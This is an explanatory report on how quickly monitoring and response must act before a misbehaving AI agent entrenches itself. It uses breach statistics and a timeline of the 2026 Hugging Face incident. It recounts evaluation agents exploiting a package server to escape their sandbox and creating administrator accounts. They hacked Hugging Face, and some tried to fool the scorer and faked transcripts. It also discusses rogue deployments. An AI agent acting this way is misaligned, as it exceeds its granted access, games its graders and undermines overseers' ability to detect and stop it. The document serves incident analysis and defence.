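# How fast oversight must detect a misbehaving AI agent before it entrenches itself

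## What does it mean for an agent to entrench itself, and which times matter?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands on a computer, browse the web, install software and send messages. It works through a task in a long series of such actions, and people seldom approve each one in advance. The companies that develop these models run large numbers of agents on their own networks, both to get work done and to find out what new models can do. One batch of security tests at OpenAI in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

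By the time someone stops a misbehaving agent, it may have created an account for itself, left a program running or sent a file to a place its operators cannot reach. Entrenchment means any step that makes an agent's unauthorised access or influence harder to remove, or lets it outlast the agent's run. A run is one working session, from when the agent receives its task until it finishes or somebody stops it. Reading a forbidden file breaks a rule but is not entrenchment, whereas creating a spare account is, because the account still works after the run ends.

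### Sandboxes, credentials and administrator rights

Developers usually place agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep whatever happens inside it from affecting other systems. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because an agent with no connections can do little useful work. OpenAI's technical report on the events of July 2026 describes a setup that gave agents a computer with a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages, and controlled their network connections separately. The packages came through an internal server, and agents under evaluation exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The term "Hugging Face incident" covers both that break-in and the related compromise of OpenAI's own research systems.

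A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a digital key, or a token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password). The computer checks only the credential, so a copy works as well as the original. The account's rights determine what the holder can then do. Ordinary users can work with a system, while administrators can also make changes such as creating accounts and installing software, read other people's files and, often, delete the records of these actions. On many systems the most powerful account is called "root", and "getting root" on a machine means taking full control of it.

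### The stages of entrenchment

The terms below come from the study of human intruders. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts intruders' techniques under fifteen goals, and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes plain definitions of most of them. Seven stages matter for entrenchment.

Entrenchment begins with a foothold, the first system or account that an intruder controls without permission. Human intruders often get one by tricking an employee with a targeted email or by exploiting a weakness in a public web server. An AI agent starts inside the network, because its operators have given it a computer and a task there. Its foothold is the first system or account it controls beyond what they gave it.

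An intruder's foothold can be fragile. CISA notes that changing a password may be enough to end it. Stolen credentials strengthen the foothold by giving access to more systems and making the intruder harder to detect, since a login with a valid password looks like any other. They can also let the intruder create more accounts. Next, the intruder gains higher privileges, usually through a software flaw or a careless setting that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's. With these privileges, the intruder can attempt lateral movement, which means spreading from the first system to others in the same network.

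Persistent access is the stage closest to the everyday sense of "entrenched". MITRE defines persistence as any technique that keeps access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Examples include creating a new account, adding a key to those a machine accepts, and installing a program that starts whenever the machine does. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's Mandiant investigators, describes malicious software on network devices that routinely survives both reboots and standard clean-up (Kutscher, 2026).

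The remaining two stages involve losses that defenders cannot reverse. An intruder may move copies or data outside the network. An AI agent could in principle send out a copy of the model it runs on, which would survive deletion of the original. An intruder may also damage logs, the records of what happened on a system, or backups, the spare copies from which defenders would restore it. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now delete backups from cloud storage so that victims must pay or rebuild. Without logs, defenders cannot see what an intruder did, so they cannot be sure that they have removed all of it.

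This is only the usual order. O'Reilly's *The Adversary’s Modus Operandi*, a chapter on the ATT&CK catalogue, points out that the sequence changes with the target and with the attacker's skills and resources, which is why the catalogue does not order its goals by time. An agent that finds an administrator's key in its first minute can skip several stages. Defenders therefore cannot assume that an agent that has not yet spread has done nothing lasting.

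### One intrusion on a timeline

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a faulty program. A restriction stops the agent from downloading a file it needs, and the agent starts looking for a way around the restriction. This example and its times are fictional.

| Time | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent exploits a flaw in the package server and takes control of an account there | First misbehaving action; foothold |
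| 09:06 | It finds an engineer's password in a file on the server | Stolen credentials |
| 09:14 | The password gives it administrator rights on the server | Higher privileges |
| 09:20 | It logs in to a second machine | Lateral movement |
| 09:28 | It creates a new administrator account | Persistent access |
| 09:30 | A monitoring program raises an alarm | Detection |
| 09:45 | The agent posts a private file on a public website | Data outside |
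| 10:00 | The engineer on call concludes that the alarm is real | Judgement |
| 10:20 | The engineer stops the agent | Halt |
| 15:00 next day | Staff remove the last of what the agent left behind | Eradication |

Breakout time is the time from first access to the first lateral movement, which is twenty minutes in this example. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intruders in 2025. Dwell time is the time from first compromise to detection, here thirty minutes. The median was 14 days in the intrusions that Kutscher reviews. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, instead counts dwell time until defenders have both detected and removed the intruder, which would make it thirty hours here.

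Response time runs from the agent's first misbehaving action until the agent is halted. It includes the time before the alarm because the agent is free to act then too. In the example, detection takes thirty minutes, judgement takes thirty and stopping the agent takes twenty, so the response time is eighty minutes.

Before responding to an alert, staff must judge whether it reflects a real incident, a step that is easy to overlook. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the US standards institute's guidance on the subject, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note that anomalies can have harmless causes and advise a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred. This review can be unusually hard with AI agents, because an agent assigned to practise hacking resembles an attacker even when it behaves as it should. On 27 June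 2026, for example, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged an agent-driven scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to a security evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had begun creating lasting administrator accounts on the package server on 26 June. Responders found evidence of this on 5 July, after the server had broken down under the agents' activity.

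That alarm was fairly quick, but it helped very little. In the fictional timeline, the alarm comes at 09:30, the private file goes out at 09:45, and the halt comes at 10:20, fifty minutes after the alarm. If a perfect monitor had raised the alarm at 09:00 and nothing else had changed, the halt would have come at 09:50, still five minutes too late to stop the file. If the company had kept its mediocre monitor but cut the combined time for judgement and stopping to ten minutes, the halt would have come at 09:40, in time. Money spent on faster detection would have been wasted here unless the company also shortened judgement and stopping.

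Ending an agent's run may not be enough for containment, which means stopping an intruder from acting or spreading further. During the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI, an agent installed a script on the company's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. Such a script can keep working after the run that installed it ends. Defenders also need to carry out eradication, which means removing everything the intruder left, such as accounts, keys and programs. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and the company also began a full rebuild of the affected cluster of machines.

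Defenders sometimes delay stopping an attacker so that they can gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues describe organisations that steer the attacker into a sandbox and watch, and they warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems. An AI developer that wants to learn why its agent misbehaved has a similar reason to let it continue, and runs a similar risk.

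### Staying on purpose and staying by accident

The fictional agent may have created the account at 09:28 so that it could return after a shutdown. That would be intended entrenchment, in which the agent takes a step in order to keep its access or keep running. Or the stolen password may have kept failing, and a new account was the quickest way to get on with the repair. The entrenchment would then be incidental, a by-product of pursuing the task.

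The Hugging Face incident looks incidental on the evidence so far. OpenAI says the agents' actions were a by-product of trying to solve the security tests it had set them. METR, whose two investigators worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the tests' solutions, whereas METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

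The agents had the same motive when they tampered with records, which in a human intruder would suggest a wish to hide from the defenders. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer, and they researched ways to fake, edit or delete the transcripts. METR found successful small-scale fakery in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, and it found little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

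On 19 July, agents in a separate run, built on a different model, found a signing key that earlier activity had left in a readable part of the package server's storage. A signing key is the secret a server uses to mark credentials as genuine. The new agents used it to make themselves administrator credentials. Because they could make more at any time, they didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server, as OpenAI notes. The agents that first obtained the key may not have planned for successors, but their access still outlasted their runs and passed to other agents.

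Intended entrenchment is more alarming, and METR has tried to estimate how far it could go. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. After examining models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged that agents inside such companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) explained that the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both judgements are about models from before the Hugging Face incident, and METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within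 months.

Whether an agent intends to stay or is merely absorbed in its task matters less for timing than one might expect. A spare account gives the same access whatever the reason it was created, and breakout, dwell and response time start and end at the same points in both cases. Their lengths may differ, because an agent that intends to stay has reason to avoid the monitors and to take the most lasting step early, while one absorbed in its task may leave obvious traces. But telling the two apart requires reading the agent's reasoning and reconstructing what it did, so responders who wait for the answer before stopping the agent lengthen the response time in both cases.

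### The halt and the next irreversible step

Staff can repair most of what the fictional agent did that morning. They can delete the new account, change the engineer's password and rebuild both machines. But they can't make the file private again once strangers have downloaded it. An irreversible step is an action like this, whose effect nobody can undo, whatever they spend. We should therefore judge any monitoring arrangement by whether it halts the agent before its next irreversible step. This applies even after an earlier one, because a company that has lost one file may still have time to save the others.

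Each such step has a detection deadline, the latest moment at which an alarm still leaves time to stop it. If it takes fifty minutes to halt the agent after an alarm, the deadline for a file that leaves at 09:45 is 08:55, five minutes before the agent has done anything wrong. After-the-fact monitoring reviews an agent's actions or reasoning once they have happened, so it cannot meet such a deadline, however accurate it is. The company would have to shorten the fifty minutes or add a blocking review, a check that the upload must pass before it goes ahead.

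## How long do human intruders go unnoticed, and how fast do they spread?

A detection deadline depends on how quickly an intruder takes steps that defenders cannot reverse. Few such timings exist for AI agents, but security companies have timed human intruders for well over a decade. Their two main figures for 2025 are a median dwell time (how long an intruder goes unnoticed) of two weeks and an average breakout time (how long an intruder takes to spread beyond the first machine) of about half an hour. These suggest that intruders had usually spread long before anyone noticed them. But the two figures describe different groups of intruders, and the companies that compile them see only part of what happens.

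### Two weeks unnoticed

Mandiant investigates break-ins at other organisations and publishes a yearly review of its cases. The latest edition covers the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, over more than 500,000 hours of work. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes unnoticed, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. About half of the intruders therefore went unnoticed for more than two weeks.

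Intruders went unnoticed for a week or less in 41.5% of cases, for one to six months in 26.7%, and for more than a year in about 6%.

The series goes back to 2011, when the median was over a year:

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Share of intrusions that victims noticed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
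| 2021 | 21 | 53% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

Dwell time fell by nine-tenths between 2017 and 2023 (left column), but the share of intrusions that victims noticed themselves also fell (right column). For the intrusions they did notice, median dwell time dropped from 57.5 days in 2017 to 9 in 2025.

In 2025 an outside organisation, such as the police or a security company, told the victim about the intruder in 34% of cases, after a median of 26 days. In another 14% the attackers announced themselves, typically with a ransom demand, after a median of seven days.

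Intruders with a reason to stay went unnoticed the longest. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities, pass their earnings to the regime, and want to collect a salary for as long as possible. Spies remove their traces and prefer the administrators' own tools to malicious software, which leaves defenders less to find. Some spies install BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets them send commands to network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Cases involving it went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives. This average is not directly comparable with the medians of 14 and 122 days.

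### Half an hour to the second machine

CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes excludes government spies. The company, which sells security software and monitoring, describes the figure as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which puts that year's average at about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data began to leave the network within four minutes of the intruder's arrival (CrowdStrike, 2026). That case is arguably more worrying than the 27-second breakout, because data theft cannot be undone.

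CrowdStrike's older 1-10-60 rule advises defenders to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and remediate it within sixty. The rule usefully separates detection, judgement and action, but its numbers are out of date. If the three periods follow one another, they add up to 71 minutes, more than twice the average breakout time. Even if the sixty minutes run from the first sign of trouble, the average criminal has been on a second machine for half an hour by the end. Detecting and investigating the intrusion within eleven minutes would leave a team eighteen minutes, rather than sixty, to stop the average breakout.

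Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which steals data or deploys ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The median time from the first group's entry to this hand-off was more than eight hours in 2022, and Kutscher puts it at 22 seconds in 2025, the shortest time in these reports. Only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved such a division of labour. This measurement also ends at the earliest activity that investigators can attribute to the second group, which is often just the first group's software automatically installing the second group's tools. The second group may not use them until later.

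Even so, the change gives defenders less time to respond. When the first group had to advertise its access and find a buyer, defenders could use the wait to remove the infection and change passwords. Now the second group can begin whenever it likes.

Defenders may have some time to act before an intruder spreads. In one investigation from 2025, a visit to a compromised website infected a computer with a program that downloads other programs. About 70 minutes later it installed a second group's tool, and about 45 minutes after that the group began to explore the network. The intruders then stole credentials, spread, copied out terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. For nearly two hours before they began exploring, the defenders had only one infected computer to deal with, and an alert of a kind that busy teams often put aside.

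Another victim suffered two intrusions in succession. The first began when someone downloaded a doctored copy of a common program, and it ended with ransomware across the network. While Mandiant was still helping the organisation recover, another doctored program let in a different criminal group. The security team, already on high alert, dealt with the second group within two hours of its arrival, before it could do serious damage. By then, though, the group had entrenched itself by moving between machines and creating new accounts.

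### Months to close a case

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), produced with the Ponemon Institute, found that organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. It draws on a survey of 602 organisations that had a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026 (law firm Alston & Bird, 2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a trade-press summary, splits the average into 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it.

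The total rose by six days from the previous report, after five years of improvement, according to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Breaches of data stored in several places took longest, at 256 days, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

The 64 days are the only figure here for what happens after detection, but they are a poor measure of how fast anyone can stop an intruder. IBM treats containment as the end of a breach's life cycle, so the period probably also includes much of the eradication work. A team may cut off an intruder on the first day and then spend two months looking for what the intruder left behind.

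The four measurements differ in almost every respect:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, dwell time | First evidence of the attacker | Detection | Attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Median, 14 days |
| Kutscher, hand-off | First group's earliest activity | Second group's earliest activity | The 9% of those attacks with a division of labour | Median, 22 seconds |
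| CrowdStrike, breakout time | First access | Move to another system | Criminal intrusions in 2025 that spread | Average, 29 minutes |
| IBM, breach life cycle | Start of the breach | Identification, then containment | 602 organisations in a survey | Average, 183 days plus 64 days |

### Averages, medians and records

Suppose that five criminals break into five companies and reach a second machine after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 108 minutes. These invented times average 29 minutes, the same as CrowdStrike's figure, but the median is 10 minutes because the slowest intruder pulls the average up. A company that always stopped intruders at 29 minutes would stop only the slowest of the five before they reached a second machine.

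CrowdStrike's announcement gives the average and fastest breakout times, but no median, measure of variation or number of intrusions, so readers can't tell what share of criminals a 29-minute response would stop. The record is even less useful for planning, because it shows that a 27-second breakout is possible but not how often one happens. Records also tend to fall as a company examines more cases, even if intruders aren't getting faster.

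The median dwell time, by contrast, doesn't reflect the long tail of slow cases. If every 2025 case in Mandiant's data had lasted only the minimum for its published band (eight days for the 8-to-30-day band, for instance), the average would still be about 45 days, more than three times the median.

This explains only part of the gap between Mandiant's 14 days and IBM's 183. Mandiant's cases could average 183 days only if nearly every one lasted as long as its band allows. The rest must come from differences in the cases or the method. IBM surveys organisations about their incidents, whereas Mandiant's investigators reconstruct events from the evidence on the machines, which is a more trustworthy way to establish timing.

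### Missing cases

Breakout time can be measured only for intruders who move beyond the first machine. It excludes those who are stopped there by defenders or find everything worth stealing there. The second group is not rare among spies. Mandiant describes advanced attackers who conduct nearly a whole operation, including exploration and theft, from poorly monitored network equipment.

The gap can distort the trend as well as the level. In the invented example, suppose the companies improve and now stop any intruder who has not spread within an hour. The 108-minute case disappears from the statistics, and the average of the remaining four drops to about nine minutes. The published figure looks much more alarming, even though no intruder has become faster. Some of the fall from 48 to 29 minutes could have happened this way. CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't include the number of intruders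 stopped before they spread, which would settle the question.

Dwell time statistics have a similar gap at the other end, since they include only intrusions that somebody has noticed. A spy who got in during 2023 and is still hidden is not counted in any year's median. If defenders find that spy in 2027, the case will add a long dwell time to the 2027 figures, so success in finding long-hidden intruders can make that year's detection look worse.

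The true dwell times of stealthy intruders are probably longer than the published ones, partly because records are lost. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, and Mandiant points out that they then cannot establish how a BRICKSTORM intruder got in more than a year before. Some attackers also clear logs and falsify the dates on files. Investigators who can count only from the earliest surviving evidence will sometimes date the start of an intrusion too late.

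Mandiant's cases also lean towards intrusions that went badly, because a company whose own staff remove an intruder after ten minutes seldom needs to hire Mandiant. In a review of ransomware in 2023, Google Cloud acknowledged that Mandiant's cases are only a sample of global activity.

The security company Sophos's *2025 Active Adversary Report* (2025) explains that the series began with cases from the company's incident-response team, which victims call in after an attack. Sophos later added cases from a sister team that supports customers of its monitoring service. Detection is probably faster in networks that professionals already watch, so the median detection time can fall simply because the monitoring team contributes more cases. Sophos has published its 2024 dataset, which lets outsiders separate the two groups of cases. They cannot do this with most of the other figures here.

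### Ransom notes and small samples

An attacker who sends a ransom note ends the dwell time on purpose. The dwell time then measures how long the attacker needed to finish the job, not how skilled the defenders were, since they hadn't noticed the intrusion. Attackers gave notice this way in 44% of the ransomware cases in Kutscher's data and 10% of the other cases. The median dwell time for ransomware was nine days overall, five when the attackers gave notice and twelve when victims discovered the intrusion themselves.

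Mandiant (2025) itself points out that these notes affect its global median. The effect looks modest in the latest data, because ransomware accounts for only 13% of investigations. Excluding those cases lowers the share of intrusions discovered within a week only from 41.5% to 40.5%. Ransomware may explain more of the long decline since 2011, but it can't easily explain all of it, because dwell times also fell sharply among victims who found the intruder without a note.

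Some of the finer breakdowns rest on few cases. Kutscher does not state the number of ransomware cases with a known dwell time, but the percentages are all multiples of one twenty-seventh, so there were probably 27 cases, or perhaps 54. The figures for Japan and the Asia-Pacific region similarly fit 43 cases in 2024 and 51 in 2025. The median there rose from 6 days to 15 between those years, a jump that a handful of long espionage cases can produce. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median fell from 27 days to 20. The global median is more reliable because it seems to rest on at least 400 cases, but a change of three days is still small compared with the differences between regions.

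Combining different kinds of outside notice can also mislead. Outside organisations, such as the police and security companies, took a median of 26 days to warn victims in both 2024 and 2025, while the median for notice from attackers rose from 5 days to 7. Yet Kutscher reports that the median for all outside notice more than doubled, from 11 days to 25. The separate 2024 medians come from the previous edition, Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, and the 11-day figure seems to combine them.

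### Who gains from an alarming number

All of these companies sell protection against the dangers they measure. CrowdStrike's announcement quotes one of its executives, Adam Meyers, saying that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win", and ends with an offer of a free trial. IBM presents its findings with advice on what to secure and an estimate that extensive use of AI and automation in security saves $1.93 million per breach. Mandiant's investigators work for Google, which sells security products.

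A commercial interest is more likely to affect which number reaches the headline and how it is explained than to make the numbers false. CrowdStrike links the faster breakouts to AI but gives no separate breakout time for intruders who used it. Kutscher is more cautious, saying that attackers are using AI to speed up their work but that most successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures, and that 2025 was not the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

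Even a cautious source like Mandiant can overstate a trend. Its full report says that ransomware operators have "collapsed" dwell times from year to year, but its data point the other way, at least for the latest year. The share of ransomware intrusions discovered within a week fell from 56.5% in 2024 to 48.1% in 2025. On the other hand, Mandiant reported falling dwell times for most of the period since 2011, even though longer times would have alarmed customers more. Its long series, based on one definition, is also better evidence than a single startling figure.

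### Why dwell time can rise while attacks speed up

Between 2024 and 2025, the average breakout time fell by 19 minutes while the median dwell time rose by three days. They can move in opposite directions because breakout time covers only the intruder's spread to a second machine, while dwell time runs until the intruder is discovered. A spy can reach a second machine within half an hour and then stay undetected for four months. Faster spreading shortens dwell time only if it makes the intruder easier to notice or leads to an earlier ransom note.

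Mandiant's median also includes spies, whom CrowdStrike's average leaves out. In 2025, espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant encountered, while groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. Kutscher attributes the longer dwell time largely to espionage and to the North Korean workers. If intrusions that take longer to notice make up a larger share of cases, the median rises even when defenders notice each kind of intruder as fast as before.

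The distribution of intrusion lengths supports this explanation. Intrusions that lasted between a week and six months rose from 41.5% to 46.8% of the total, and the typical intrusion by a spy or fraudulent worker, at 122 days, falls in that range. But intrusions longer than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%, so the higher median does not mean that the longest intrusions are becoming more common. The median may even have risen partly because defenders searched better in 2025 and found quiet intruders they would have missed a year earlier.

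Defenders can have little time to act even when dwell time is long, because an intruder who stays for 122 days may have created spare accounts within the first hour. Each further day gives the intruder more chances to take something irreplaceable and leaves defenders more to find and remove.

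## How fast did OpenAI's agents move in the Hugging Face incident, and when were they noticed?

Three organisations have described the Hugging Face incident from different sides, so it can show how a single intrusion unfolds, which averages and medians can't. OpenAI has published a list of the main events, most of them timed to the minute. METR studied the agents' messages and reasoning from the central week, and Hugging Face, the victim, described the break-in. All times are in UTC.

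### From a stray file to administrator rights

The earliest sign OpenAI has found is from 07:59 on 20 April, when agents wrote a file to the package server. They needed the server only to download software, but the credential they all shared also let them write to it.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get onto the internet by attacking the package server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note on the server at 17:06 asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and started leaving their own, which grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended.

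An attack on the package server first succeeded at 18:24 on 26 May, and agents used it to reach the internet. The same evening, agents in an unrelated workload misused a browsing service that gave them limited internet access. They found access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and wrote a file to Hugging Face at 20:04. By 20:54 they were sending web requests through a relay they had built there. OpenAI has found no link between this relay and the break-in that Hugging Face later disclosed.

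Agents gained administrator rights a month later, while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. At 20:15 on 26 June, they obtained an administrator's credential for the package server. They created one administrator account at 20:28 and another at 20:37, so within 22 minutes they had two more ways to get back in. At 23:01 they downloaded an add-on for running their own commands on the server, but the first confirmed use of such an add-on was at 04:55 on 29 June.

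### The missed chances

Around 26 May, while this was happening, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes no response to these observations.

The alert of 27 June came at most 28 hours after the agents had become administrators. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to get into the network. They apparently missed the two new accounts, but they already knew the rest when the on-call staff mistakenly advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Stopping it that day would have ended it more than a day before the first confirmed use of the add-on.

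The agents then revealed their activity by overloading the server, which failed late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, almost nine days after the agents had become administrators. Less than five and a half hours later, at 01:16 on 6 July, the company had a rebuilt server online. It had no message board, and the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights was blocked. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server's maker and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

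Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. Agents got onto the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the server came back. For part of that time, OpenAI had paused the cybersecurity tests these agents were taking, so they needed at most 24 hours after the tests restarted to get out. The earliest agents in METR's data began work at about 21:00 on 7 July, about three hours before agents got online.

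OpenAI's top executives had also received a more general warning. Two employees told them by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a summary of a *New York Times* investigation reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible for the models to be released on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper saw the messages. The employees warned of a gap in monitoring rather than a particular intrusion, so their emails don't count as a detection.

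Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, trace the missed chances back to late May. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the on-call staff of 27 June lacked information, lacked the authority to stop a costly run, or thought that a hacking test was supposed to look like that, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

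### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to METR, about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards.

Many of these agents had tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that unsolved group. Some agents could keep working for days, and they spent the time looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a new message board on the rebuilt server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

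On the morning of 9 July, the agents broke into a sandbox that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running for similar security tests. They did not get into Modal's own systems, but the sandbox gave them a base outside OpenAI. At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

The first breach of Hugging Face itself came at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when an agent got one of the company's servers to return internal data. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, credentials for Hugging Face's live systems were on the message board. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack, and the share of agents on the board taking part soon rose from about 20% before the breach to over 90%.

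They still needed eleven and a half hours to get from reading data to running commands. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face worker, a machine that processes users' datasets. After that the agents spread faster:

- By 17:58 they had confirmed that their commands ran on several workers.
- At 19:32 they found a private key for the company's source code.
- At 20:18 they extracted a key to its private network.
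- Around midnight they obtained an administrator's view of a cluster of machines, though without the power to change it.
- Early on 12 July they showed that they could also start privileged programs in other clusters.

OpenAI puts the whole progression, from one worker to administrator-level control across several clusters, at under 13 hours.

If reaching a second worker counts as lateral movement, the breakout time was at most 1 hour 51 minutes measured from the first command, or more than 13 hours measured from the first data leak. Both figures are well above the 29-minute average that CrowdStrike reports for criminals.

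At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but it thinks an outside process killed them, since they had shown no sign of expecting to run out of budget together. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so its biggest interruption seems to have been accidental. The times after 01:30 are therefore for a smaller group of agents, and the full group might have been faster.

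The remaining agents carried on for another day and a half. They joined a machine to Hugging Face's private network at 22:59 on 12 July and were downloading its source code by 00:50 on 13 July, less than 33 hours after the first command. In all, the agents ran code on 41 workers and took four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern the security tests.

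### METR's counts and their limits

METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 figure is probably more reliable than the 700, because it closely matches the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found with a simple text search for use of the board, whereas deciding whether an agent took part in the attack requires interpreting what it did.

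METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with the transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did most of the reading and much of the interpretation. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed them.

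The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the times METR gives are approximate. METR reconstructed them and checked its method against twenty exact times from OpenAI. It estimates that its data include a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says the removals, other than those it points out, took out nothing important to its conclusions. The agreement excluded the security compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and the quality of OpenAI's response. As a result, no independent investigator has published a check of the May observation, the decision of 27 June or the events of 19 July, and the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

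The evidence is better for the break-in itself. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the two accounts agree on the order of events and nearly always on the day. They differ on details, such as how many working Hugging Face credentials the agent found on 10 July (METR mentions two, OpenAI fourteen).

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts its security signals to separate real threats from everyday noise. A correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also asked Modal to shut the agents out of the customer's sandbox. METR found that on 13 July agents were trying to work out why they had suddenly lost access.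 One concluded from the error messages that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

The disclosure does not give the hour of the first alarm, but the timing of the agents' activity suggests the latest it could have been. Hugging Face dates the actions it recovered from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, in a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. If the last action roughly marks the lock-out, Hugging Face noticed the agents and shut them out within 58 hours of the first leak. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after that leak.

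The agents were still able to take the source code within 58 hours. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that a signal went unread at first, although the company does not say so.

The agents took far more actions than a person could follow live. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the attack, contains 17,613 actions. According to the daily count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July, an average of one every eleven seconds. The replay includes only what Hugging Face could recover from the agents' logs on one sandbox.

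Hugging Face also had to use AI to make sense of the logs. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. A company that waits until after an alarm to find a model it can use will take longer to respond.

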